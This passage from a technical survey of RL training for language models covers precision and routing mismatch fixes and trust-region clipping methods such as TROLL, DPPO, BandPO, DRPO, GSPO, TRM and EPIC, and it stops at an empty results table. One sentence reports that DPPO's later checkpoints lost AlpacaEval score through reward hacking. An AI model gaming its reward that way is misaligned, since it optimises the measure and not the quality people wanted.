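Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, proposed changing the number format from BF16 to FP16 instead. Both formats use 16 bits, including one for the sign. BF16 uses 8 bits for range and 7 for precision, while FP16 uses 5 and 10. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16, so FP16's rounding errors are eight times smaller. Developers prefer BF16 for pretraining because very small gradients can round to zero in FP16, but multiplying the loss by a large number and dividing the gradients by it afterward avoids this.

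With FP16, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller. To test the effect on training, the researchers chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5B model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should get close to 100% on them. The table shows peak training accuracy, with two values where the researchers reported results from two training libraries.

| Method | Format | Peak accuracy | Outcome |
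|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73%, 84% | collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling | BF16 | 82%, 88% | collapsed |
| GRPO with whole-response weighting and masking | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99% | stable |

With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. This suggests that some earlier comparisons may have measured how well each algorithm tolerated rounding errors. FP16 also helped with a 14B dense model and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Training in BF16 while sampling with 32-bit numbers was stable too, but sampling took almost three times as long.

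FP16 reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. One of the two libraries still showed occasional spikes, and Qi, Liu and colleagues warn that very large models may exceed the format's range. Developers also have a reason to choose lower-precision 8-bit formats, which are faster.

### Replaying the routing

For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues proposed Rollout Routing Replay (R3). The sampler records which experts processed each token, and the trainer sends the token to those same experts. The trainer still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to learn.

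Replay halved the estimated KL divergence for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 0.00075 nats, close to the dense model's level. It therefore removes the mismatch caused by routing but not the mismatch from other sources. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system that includes R3, notes that R3 has no effect on dense models.

The table shows runs of up to 180 steps with one update per batch. Scores are the best average over four mathematics tests, in percent.

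| Method | Fine-tuned model | Collapse | Base model | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.23 | step 60 | 61.69 | step 105 |
| With truncated importance sampling | 66.24 | step 105 | 69.22 | none |
| With R3 | 71.83 | none | 70.73 | none |
| With both | 70.14 | none | 69.17 | none |

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates all these numbers, so the collapses are the more reliable result. Adding truncated importance sampling to R3 did not help, perhaps because little mismatch remained to correct. R3 also prevented a collapse on software engineering tasks and slowed training by only 3.45%.

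An earlier form of replay, introduced with GSPO (a method that clips whole responses), reuses the routing that the trainer recomputes before its first update. This prevents later updates from changing the routing, but it cannot correct a difference between the sampler and the trainer. DeepSeek has replayed the sampler's routing since its V3-0324 model and calls this crucial for stability.

### Identical arithmetic

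Only bitwise-identical computation removes the numerical mismatch completely. VeXact achieves this by running the same model code in the sampler and the trainer, with kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This also closes the deployment gap if the same software generates responses for users.

The fixed order makes computation slower, because software normally adapts the order to the size of the batch. Faster fixed-order kernels have since appeared, including some that DeepSeek developed for its V4 model. Other developers accept a small remaining mismatch. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run in which sampling and training shared one copy of the weights, computed the logits with 32-bit numbers and used the same experts, but ran on different kernels.

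Using identical arithmetic in the sampler and trainer does not correct for stale weights. In the Avalon-M1 run, training continued while the model was generating responses, so some responses came from older weights. Clipping is better suited to this problem because recomputed probabilities can show how far updates have moved the policy. Marek and Ryabinin found in 2026 that corrections for stale weights, such as PPO's clipping, work for that purpose but fail against numerical mismatch. A system that generates responses while it trains may therefore need both a limit on updates and closely matched software for the sampler and trainer.

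## From late 2025: limits on the next-token distribution

PPO, GRPO and DAPO use only the sampled token's importance ratio to determine whether to clip. TRPO's theory instead limits how far the whole next-token distribution moves. Four methods published between October 2025 and June 2026 are designed to approximate such a limit more closely while remaining practical for language-model training.

### What one sampled token reveals

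Total variation distance equals half the average of |ratio − 1| over tokens drawn from the rollout policy, so PPO's test estimates that average from a single token. When the earlier toy distribution moves from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), |ratio − 1| is 0.17 if the sampler drew "so" or "but", and 0.5 if it drew "if". The distance is the same whichever token was drawn, but with ε = 0.2 only the ratio for "if" is outside the interval.

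Qi and colleagues illustrated the problem in February 2026 with a rare and a common token.

| Token | Rollout probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO's interval (ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | outside |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | inside |

PPO stops reinforcing the rare token but keeps pushing the common one down, although the common token's probability has changed by 19 times as much. Rounding differences between the sampler and the trainer also disturb the ratios of rare tokens far more than their probabilities. Such tokens come up regularly; *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou et al., 2026) found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less.

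Qi and colleagues tested whether clipping rare tokens slows learning by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO's clipping interval but without clipping tokens whose rollout probability was below 0.1. The reward rose substantially faster, and removing both bounds for these tokens worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper bound kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower bound sped up early learning, but entropy then collapsed and the reward fell. These results complicate the reasoning behind DAPO, which widened only the upper bound because widening the lower one could drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

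They also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often in a 4B model. The lists contain numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which they take as a sign that clipping blocks useful learning. But the lists also contain "the" and the comma, and without each token's overall frequency they are weak evidence, much weaker than the experiment that removed the bounds.

### TROLL: projecting back inside a KL limit

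Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replaced clipping with a limit on the KL divergence at every position. If the network's distribution $\pi_\theta$ has moved too far from the old policy, TROLL substitutes the closest distribution within the limit:

$$\pi_{\text{proj}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) \leq \delta$$

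The solution is a weighted geometric average of the two distributions, rescaled to sum to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{proj}} \propto \pi_{\text{old}}^{\,\eta/(1+\eta)}\ \pi_\theta^{\,1/(1+\eta)}$$

A larger η brings the result closer to the old policy. The software searches for the η at which the divergence equals δ, which Becker and colleagues set to 0.05 nats.

Suppose an update takes the toy distribution from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.12, 0.03), a divergence of 0.15 nats. With η ≈ 0.93, the projection gives about (0.75, 0.19, 0.06). If the sampler drew "so" with a positive advantage, PPO would compute a ratio of 1.42 and drop the token's gradient. TROLL uses the projected ratio, 0.75/0.6 = 1.25, and differentiates through the projection. The gradient can no longer increase the divergence, but it can still shift probability between tokens along the boundary.

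The projection exists only inside the training objective, so the network's own output may remain outside the limit. TROLL therefore adds a second term that pulls the output toward its projection:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{proj}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\,A_t \;-\; \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proj}}\big)$$

The software treats $\pi_{\text{proj}}$ as fixed in the second term, which is zero wherever the output is already within the limit.

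Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, too many to store a probability for each one at every position. TROLL keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 99.999% of the probability, up to 64 tokens, and always includes the sampled token. Usually 5 to 10 tokens are enough. In a test with 256-token responses, full distributions would have needed about 296 GiB of memory, but TROLL added only 6.3 GiB across four chips. It lengthened each training iteration by 17% for a 1.7B model and by 9% for a 4B model. The extra computation depends on the size of the vocabulary, not the size of the network, so it takes up a smaller share of training time as models grow.

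Becker and colleagues compared TROLL with ordinary clipping at ε = 0.2. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in percent after training on mathematics problems, with advantages computed with either GRPO or PPO's additional network.

| Test | GRPO, clipping | GRPO, TROLL | PPO, clipping | PPO, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 43.9 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 52.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 23.4 | 40.8 |
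| AMC | 72.0 | 79.0 | 69.4 | 78.0 |
| MATH500 | 88.9 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 91.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 46.5 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 52.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.7 | 49.7 | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| Minerva | 43.1 | 39.1 | 40.5 | 42.5 |

With PPO's advantages, TROLL scored higher than clipping on all seven tests. With GRPO's, it scored higher on three, tied on one and scored lower on three, including a drop of nearly 8 points on MATH500. Becker and colleagues attribute the lower scores to slight overfitting, since accuracy on the training problems kept rising. On programming tasks, TROLL beat clipping by 7 to 18 points across several sizes of Qwen3.

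TROLL projected slightly more than 0.1% of tokens for most of training, about the same share that PPO clipped, so the gains did not come simply from restraining more tokens. It also worked better with old data. When the researchers raised the batch size from 256 to 2,048, and so made eight times as many updates per batch, TROLL remained stable while clipping got worse with each doubling. But they did not compare TROLL with DAPO's wider upper bound, which might have reduced its advantage, and they tested only dense models with up to 14 billion parameters.

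### DPPO: masking by divergence

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), from Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's on–off decision but bases it on a divergence $D_t$ between the rollout policy μ and the current policy π. Each token's term in the objective is $M_t\, r_t A_t$, with the mask

$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_t\,(r_t - 1) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

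The first condition holds when the token's probability is already above its rollout value and the advantage is positive, or below it and the advantage is negative. As in PPO, the mask therefore never blocks an update that moves the probability back toward its rollout value.

Computing $D_t$ over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so DPPO has two approximations. The binary version considers only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. Its total variation distance is simply the change in the sampled token's probability:

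$$D_t^{\text{TV}} = |\pi(y_t) - \mu(y_t)|$$

and its KL divergence is

$$D_t^{\text{KL}} = \mu(y_t) \ln\frac{\mu(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)} + \big(1-\mu(y_t)\big) \ln\frac{1-\mu(y_t)}{1-\pi(y_t)}$$

The top-K version tracks the K most likely tokens under the rollout policy, plus the sampled token, and groups all other tokens together. Grouping can hide changes in individual token probabilities but never increases the measured divergence, so neither approximation exceeds the true divergence. In one run, the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, which leaves little for the top-20 version to miss.

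The binary version can miss a lot more. It corrects PPO's scale by measuring how much probability a change moves, but like PPO's ratio, it misses changes among the tokens that the sampler did not draw. This seems to have mattered little in practice, since DPPO with the top 20 tokens did no better than the binary version on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

In the main experiments, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five settings: Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with and without routing replay (R3), the same model with LoRA (which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights), the post-trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Qwen3-8B-Base. The baselines were CISPO and GRPO with a clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.27. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher AIME scores in all five settings. CISPO collapsed on the 30B base model without R3, and GRPO collapsed on the post-trained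 model. On the 30B base model, DPPO without R3 outperformed the baselines with R3, and adding R3 improved DPPO further. The paper reports these results as learning curves, so the gains are hard to quantify exactly.

In an experiment by Qi and colleagues with a learned reward, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached a reward of 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO after 150 steps. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 59.4% before training to 80.9% with DPPO and 77.1% with GRPO. By step 450, DPPO's reward had reached 70.3, but the later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, which they attribute to reward hacking. A better limit on each batch's update therefore does not prevent over-optimization.

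### How strict DPPO is on common tokens

The change in a token's probability equals its rollout probability times the change in its ratio. As Yao and colleagues point out, the binary total variation rule is therefore the same as

$$|r_t - 1| \leq \frac{\delta}{\mu(y_t)}$$

This is PPO's clipping with an interval that widens as tokens get rarer. Since μ is at most 1, δ/μ is never smaller than δ. If δ equals PPO's ε, DPPO is therefore looser than PPO on nearly every token and never stricter. With δ and ε both at 0.2, both methods let the common token fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which DPPO allows because the drop of 0.19 is less than δ. DPPO is stricter than PPO only on tokens whose rollout probability is above δ/ε, which can happen only if δ is smaller than ε.

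The table shows how far a sampled token's probability can move, in the direction its advantage favors, before each rule stops reinforcing the change. The values are rounded.

| Rollout probability | GRPO baseline (0.8 to 1.27) | DPPO, TV, δ = 0.2 | DPPO, TV, δ = 0.15 | DPPO, KL, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00013 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.013 | 0 to 0.21 | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.08 |
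| 0.3 | 0.24 to 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

Qi and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for the total variation version in four of the five Qwen3 settings. In those runs, DPPO did not limit decreases in token probability any more than the baseline did. It was stricter only on increases for tokens with rollout probabilities between 0.74 and 0.8, where its limit was tighter by at most about 0.01. Its advantage in those runs must have come almost entirely from letting the probabilities of other tokens change more. The total variation runs with LoRA and the separate stability tests used δ = 0.15, which blocks the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. The KL version, which used δ = 0.05 throughout, also blocks it.

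In the test of different thresholds, the total variation version performed about equally well with δ at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, although the lowest value lets the common token's probability fall only to 0.89 and the highest lets it fall to 0.79. Together, the experiments support the claim that PPO is too strict on rare tokens much more strongly than the claim that it is too lenient on common ones.

Giving rare tokens more room also risks very large gradients. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 stays within DPPO's limit, but its importance ratio still multiplies its gradient by 100. In the Qwen3 experiments, Qi and colleagues capped this multiplier at 5 for every method.

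### BandPO: clipping bounds from a divergence limit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, arrived at nearly the same rule from the opposite direction. They started with a limit δ on the divergence of the full distribution and asked how high or low one token's ratio could go without breaking it. The extremes occur when all other tokens shrink or grow by the same factor, because any other arrangement uses up more of the allowed divergence. For a token with old probability $p$, the problem with over 100,000 variables then reduces to one equation in the ratio $r$:

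$$p\,f(r) + (1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-rp}{1-p}\right) = \delta$$

The function $f$ determines the type of divergence. The equation has one solution below 1 and one above it, and these become the clipping bounds. (If the limit is so loose that the token could reach a probability of 0 or 1, the bound is that value.) For total variation distance and the χ² divergence, the bounds are

$$1 \pm \frac{\delta}{p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \pm \sqrt{\frac{\delta(1-p)}{p}}$$

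The first pair gives DPPO's binary total variation rule. With the KL divergence, the equation becomes DPPO's binary KL rule. Li and colleagues also chose δ = 0.05 for most of their experiments.

BandPO's derivation shows that if a token's ratio is outside the bounds, the whole distribution has broken the limit. The distribution may also have broken the limit when the ratio is inside the bounds, because the probabilities of the other tokens may have changed.

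The KL equation has no closed-form solution, so BandPO finds the bounds by bisection on the GPU. Li and colleagues suggest a precomputed table where speed matters. But the gradient depends only on whether a token is past its bound, which can be determined without a solver by comparing the binary divergence with δ, as DPPO does.

Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times. The table shows average accuracy in percent on AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. "Relaxed" means BandPO with its bounds on common tokens loosened to match DAPO's.

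| Model | GRPO | DAPO's bounds | BandPO, relaxed | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 37.37 | 39.46 | 39.31 | 40.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.57 | 20.47 | 20.54 | 22.00 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 49.04 | 48.37 | 50.57 | 51.44 |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 44.08 | 46.57 | 47.17 | 47.41 |

The relaxed version directly tests whether stricter limits on common tokens help. Loosening these limits lowered the average for all four models, but only by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Changing δ from 0.05 to 0.03 or 0.10 lowered the 3B model's average slightly more, by about 1.6 points.

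BandPO also changed which tokens lost their learning signal. In the 3B runs, it clipped about as many tokens as ordinary GRPO, while DAPO's bounds clipped only half as many. With fixed bounds, about a fifth of all clipping hit tokens whose probability was below 0.2 and rising. Under ordinary GRPO, this share reached 60% in the first 50 steps, just as entropy collapsed. BandPO reduced the share to nearly zero and, without clipping less overall, finished with an entropy of about 0.2, compared with 0.02 for GRPO.

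### DRPO: a limit that pushes back

DPPO and BandPO stop reinforcing a token once it is past the boundary, but they do nothing to bring it back. A tiny change in probability near the boundary can also switch the token's gradient from full strength to zero. Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), from Yao and colleagues, replaces the mask with a penalty:

$$r_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\mu(y_t)\,(r_t - 1)^2$$

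For a single token, this expression is highest when the probability has moved by exactly δ in the direction of the advantage, which is DPPO's boundary. Compared with the ordinary surrogate, the penalty multiplies each token's gradient by the weight

$$w_t = 1 - \text{sign}\big(A_t(r_t - 1)\big)\,\frac{|\pi(y_t) - \mu(y_t)|}{\delta}$$

The table gives the weights for a token with a positive advantage and a rollout probability of 0.3, with ε = δ = 0.2.

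| New probability | PPO | DPPO | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The weight shrinks as the token approaches the boundary and turns negative beyond it, where the gradient lowers the token's probability. If the token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient corrects it more strongly.

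DRPO adapts the penalty from *Simple Policy Optimization*, which lacks the factor μ and therefore places its boundary at a fixed ratio. For the rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, Simple Policy Optimization with ε = 0.2 would give a weight of −494, enough to dominate a batch, while DRPO gives 0.95.

Yao and colleagues compared five objectives in six settings across four models, testing Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with three combinations of 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. DRPO matched or exceeded the best of the other four in every setting. GRPO and *Simple Policy Optimization* were often unstable and tended to collapse early with 8-bit arithmetic. DPPO was stable on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base but learned more slowly than DRPO and performed worse at the end of training.

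However, DPPO's main runs all used δ = 0.15. A search over thresholds confirmed that this value was best for the 30B model with 16-bit arithmetic, where DPPO still performed worse than DRPO. When both sampling and training used 8-bit numbers, δ = 0.6 worked best, and DPPO matched DRPO. Part of DRPO's advantage was therefore that it worked everywhere with the same setting.

Three ablations examined the form of the penalty:

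- Removing the factor $|A_t|$ lowered accuracy and made training unstable. Without it, the boundary lies at a distance of δ times the advantage. In the earlier group of eight responses with two correct, tokens in correct responses would get three times as much room as tokens in wrong ones.
- Penalties based on the KL divergence or total variation distance did worse, even with the factor $|A_t|$. The gradient of the sampled KL penalty depends on the ratio, which brings back PPO's problem with rare tokens. The gradient of the total variation penalty depends only on the direction of a change and ignores its size.
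- Applying DRPO's penalty only beyond DPPO's boundary worked about as well as applying it everywhere. The benefit thus seems to come from pulling tokens back, and the gradual weakening inside the boundary adds little.

One reported setting does not fit this explanation. Yao and colleagues give DRPO's threshold as δ = 12.5. Because a probability cannot change by more than 1, this threshold would keep the weight between 0.92 and 1.08, so it could never reverse. The number may instead be the value of 1/(2δ), the coefficient of the squared term, and the caption of their tuning test calls it a coefficient. The boundary would then be at 0.04, and the alternative they tried, 2.5, would put it at 0.2. Anyone reproducing the method would first need to settle which reading is correct.

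### How the four methods compare

| Method | What it measures | Extra work | Beyond the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROLL | KL divergence over up to 64 likely tokens | stores their probabilities and solves a small problem for about 0.1% of tokens | gradient runs along the boundary, and a second term pulls the output back |
| DPPO, binary | change in the sampled token's probability, or its binary KL divergence | almost none | gradient stops |
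| DPPO, top-K | divergence over the likeliest tokens (20 in the tests) | the sampler must report their probabilities | gradient stops |
| BandPO | the sampled token's ratio, with bounds that depend on its probability | a numerical search for the KL version | gradient stops |
| DRPO | change in the sampled token's probability | almost none | gradient reverses |

Only TROLL and top-K DPPO measure something close to the whole distribution. The other methods need less compute. DPPO compares the current policy directly with the probabilities that the sampler returned, so the trainer does not need to recompute the old policy's probabilities. Qi and colleagues estimate that skipping this step reduces training compute by about 25%.

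None of the four methods can stop a single large step from overshooting the limit, and neither can PPO's clipping. In later updates, TROLL and DRPO push the policy back, while DPPO and BandPO rely on the gradients of other tokens to move it back.

The experiments do not establish which of the four methods is best, because only DRPO's include another of the four as a baseline. TROLL improves on symmetric clipping, and DPPO and BandPO improve on versions of GRPO, but their experiments use different models and data. In all the results, the probabilities of rare tokens can change much more than PPO allows without destabilizing training, as long as some limit remains on how much probability moves.

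## From 2025: limits on whole responses and prefixes

The limits on next-token distributions apply to each position separately. But each token becomes part of the context for every later token, so a long response can change a great deal even when every position stays within its limit.

If an update moves 0.1% of the probability at every position to tokens that the rollout policy would never write, the total variation distance between the new policy and the rollout policy is 0.001 at each position. But only 1.7% of the new policy's 4,096-token responses contain none of those tokens ($0.999^{4096}$), so the distance between the two policies' distributions over whole responses is 0.983. This is the worst case. If probability moves between tokens that both policies often write, the distance grows more slowly, at first roughly with the square root of the length.

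### Bounds for long responses

The version of TRPO's bound that Qi and colleagues derived for language models covers responses of at most $T$ tokens. It starts from an exact formula, $J(\pi) - J(\mu) = L'(\pi) - \Delta$, with

$$L'(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R(y)\sum_t (r_t - 1)\Big], \qquad \Delta = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R(y)\sum_t (r_t - 1)\Big(1 - \prod_{j>t} r_j\Big)\Big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward, μ the rollout policy and $r_t$ the importance ratio. The surrogate $L'$ treats each token's change as if the rollout policy would still write the rest of the response. The error Δ comes from changes that occur together. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance in any context. At position $t$, the first factor in Δ averages at most $2D$ in size, and the second at most $2(T-t)D$, because $T-t$ tokens follow. Adding up the products gives

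$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\geq\; L'(\pi) - 2\xi T(T-1)D^2$$

where ξ is the largest absolute reward. At $T$ = 4,096, ξ = 1 and $D$ = 0.2, DPPO's threshold in most of its main tests, the penalty is about 1.3 million. The expected reward cannot change by more than 2, so the bound is useless at this setting. Keeping the penalty below 0.1 requires a $D$ of about 0.00005.

The second bound replaces the factor that grows with the remaining length by its maximum, 2:

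$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\geq\; L'(\pi) - 4\xi\bar{D}, \qquad \bar{D} = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{TV}}(s_t)\Big]$$

$\bar{D}$ adds up the distances at all positions in a response and averages only over responses, although Qi and colleagues call it an average. It grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$, and it depends only on contexts the rollout policy reaches, so software can estimate it from data. With a distance of 0.2 at every position, the penalty is still about 3,300. The bound helps more when few tokens change. If an update moves 0.05% of the probability at ten positions and none elsewhere, the penalty is 0.02, compared with 8.4 under the first bound.

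However, the second bound can never guarantee an improvement; it can only limit how much harm an update does. Moving a given amount of probability raises the expected reward by at most that amount times the gap between the best and worst rewards, so $L'$ is at most $2\xi\bar{D}$, which is half the penalty. Practical thresholds are thousands of times looser than the first bound would allow, so the evidence for them is experimental.

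### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), start from the reward. A checker scores the whole response, so they argue that the importance ratio and clipping should apply to the whole response too. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios,

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

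and puts it into PPO's clipped objective in place of the token ratio. All tokens in a response therefore get the same weight, and clipping removes either all of their signals or none. Without the root, a few tokens could make the ratio swing wildly, and responses of different lengths would need different intervals.

The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, used an interval of 0.9997 to 1.0004. This narrow interval applies to a per-token average, so the probability of a whole response can still change a lot. A 1,000-token response can become 1.49 times as likely before clipping takes effect, and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely.

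In tests on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch, GSPO reached higher rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO for the same compute, even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. GSPO also trained properly without routing replay, which GRPO needed. After each update, about 10% of the experts that processed a given response changed. This caused large changes in individual token ratios but had much less effect on their average.

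GSPO's benefit seems to come from the clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with a version that kept the response-level clipping but dropped the importance weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. With an interval as narrow as Qwen's, the weights are usually close to 1. Because of the root, $s$ is not the true importance ratio of the response, so it cannot fully correct for old data. Like the average in DeepSeek's sequence masking, it can also miss large changes that cancel out.

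### Trust Region Masking: discarding the response

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the worst token instead of the average one. The paper first derives tighter bounds on the error. The classical proof assumes that the distance between the contexts two policies reach grows in proportion to the number of earlier tokens. But KL divergences add up along a response, so by Pinsker's inequality the distance grows at most with the square root of that number. When the largest KL divergence in any context, δ, is small, the error is at most $\tfrac{4}{3}T^{3/2}\delta$. Another bound, $4TD\,D_{\text{seq}}$, uses the distance $D_{\text{seq}}$ between the distributions over whole responses.

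The table gives their example, with $T$ = 4,096, rewards between 0 and 1, δ = 0.0001 nats, $D$ = 0.005 and $D_{\text{seq}}$ = 0.05.

| Bound | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, using δ | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Classical, using $D$ | $T^2$ | 839 |
| Using δ and the square root | $T^{3/2}$ | 35 |
| Using $D$ and $D_{\text{seq}}$ | $T$ | 4.1 |

The smallest bound, 4.1, is about 400 times tighter than the first but still exceeds the highest possible reward. In this example the expected reward can change by at most 0.05, the distance between the two distributions over responses. The $T^{3/2}$ bound falls below 0.1 only when δ is below about 0.0000003 nats.

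Trust Region Masking (TRM) then keeps a response only if every position passes:

$$M(y) = \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_t \text{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \leq \delta\Big]$$

Software multiplies the whole response's gradient by $M$. An exact test needs the sampler's logits for the full vocabulary, but the k2 estimator can be used instead and takes less computation. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that masking only the token that fails the test would not be enough, because the policies would still differ at that position and the error accumulates over the response.

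Discarding responses does not establish the guarantee, however. The theorem requires the KL divergence to be at most δ in every context that can occur. The mask removes responses only if this condition fails, in which case the bound does not apply. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that masking also removes noisy gradients and that the share of accepted responses tests whether the condition holds. They recommend keeping that share above 70%, although strictly speaking a single rejected response shows that the condition has failed.

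In their experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base trained stably with either a limit of 0.05 nats on the worst token or a limit of 0.001 nats on the average. Doubling either limit made training fail, but the two doubled limits worked together. In their summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Li, Liu and colleagues write that TRM "completely eliminates training collapse", a broad claim to base on one model trained on mathematics.

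The rule also rejects long responses more often. If one token in 10,000 breaks the limit, TRM accepts about 90% of 1,000-token responses but 37% of 10,000-token ones. A length-neutral variant averages |ratio − 1| over the response, but a long response can then pass despite a few tokens with large deviations.

### Correcting for the prefix

A violation near the end of a response cannot have affected the contexts of earlier tokens, yet TRM discards those tokens too. A more precise unit is the prefix, the part of a response up to and including a given token. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, show that an exact correction for old data weights token $t$ by the prefix ratio

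$$r_{1:t} = \prod_{k=1}^{t} r_k$$

This corrects for the probability of reaching the context as well as the probability of choosing the token. The correction excludes later tokens because the exact advantage already averages over possible continuations.

The product of the earlier tokens' ratios is too unstable to use directly, and its extreme values tend to occur late in a response. Lei and colleagues' method, MinPRO, therefore uses the smallest of these ratios instead. If one earlier token has become ten times less likely, every later token gets at most a tenth of its usual weight. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on data that was two steps old, rewards under GRPO and GSPO were lower and fluctuated strongly, and CISPO collapsed even without the delay. MinPRO had the best peak scores on models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. However, it does not fully remove the dependence on length,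 because the smallest ratio so far can fall but never rise as the response continues.

### EPIC: a limit for each prefix

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, use the prefix ratio to decide what to clip. They measure its departure from 1 with

$$\phi(r) = r - 1 - \ln r$$

which has the same form as the k3 estimator. Averaged over responses from the rollout policy, $\phi(r_{1:t})$ equals the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over prefixes of length $t$. EPIC aims for a budget of δ per token and tests each prefix with the rule

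$$\phi(r_{1:t}) \leq \frac{t\,\delta}{\bar{p}_t}, \qquad \bar{p}_t = \mu(y_{1:t} \mid x)^{1/t}$$

Here $\bar{p}_t$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the prefix, so the rule allows larger ratio changes for prefixes made of unlikely tokens. The experiments used δ = 0.002 for increases and 0.0005 for decreases. The software computes the ratio at each of these two limits and uses the results as clipping bounds. It weights each token's gradient by $(r_{1:t})^{1/t}$, which prevents the weight from exploding as the prefix gets longer.

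If a response has a negative advantage and its prefix has become too likely, PPO keeps pushing the probability down. EPIC's extra cap removes the gradient in this case, so it can also block a useful correction.

The table applies the three clipping rules to a four-token response with a positive advantage. Each token had a rollout probability of 0.5. GRPO uses ε = 0.2, and the other methods use their published settings.

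| Token | New probability | Token ratio | Prefix ratio | EPIC's upper limit | GRPO | GSPO | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.09 | kept | clipped | kept |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.13 | kept | clipped | clipped |
| 3 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 1.16 | clipped | clipped | clipped |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.19 | kept | clipped | clipped |

GRPO clips only the third token. GSPO clips all four because the geometric mean of their ratios is 1.10. EPIC keeps the first token and clips the other three, including the fourth, whose own probability has not changed. If the fourth token's probability had fallen to 0.33, the ratio of the whole response would be 0.97. GSPO would then keep every token, while EPIC would still clip the second and third.

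### EPIC's results

Li, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics, with eight updates per batch and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. CTPO is another method that clips prefix ratios.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
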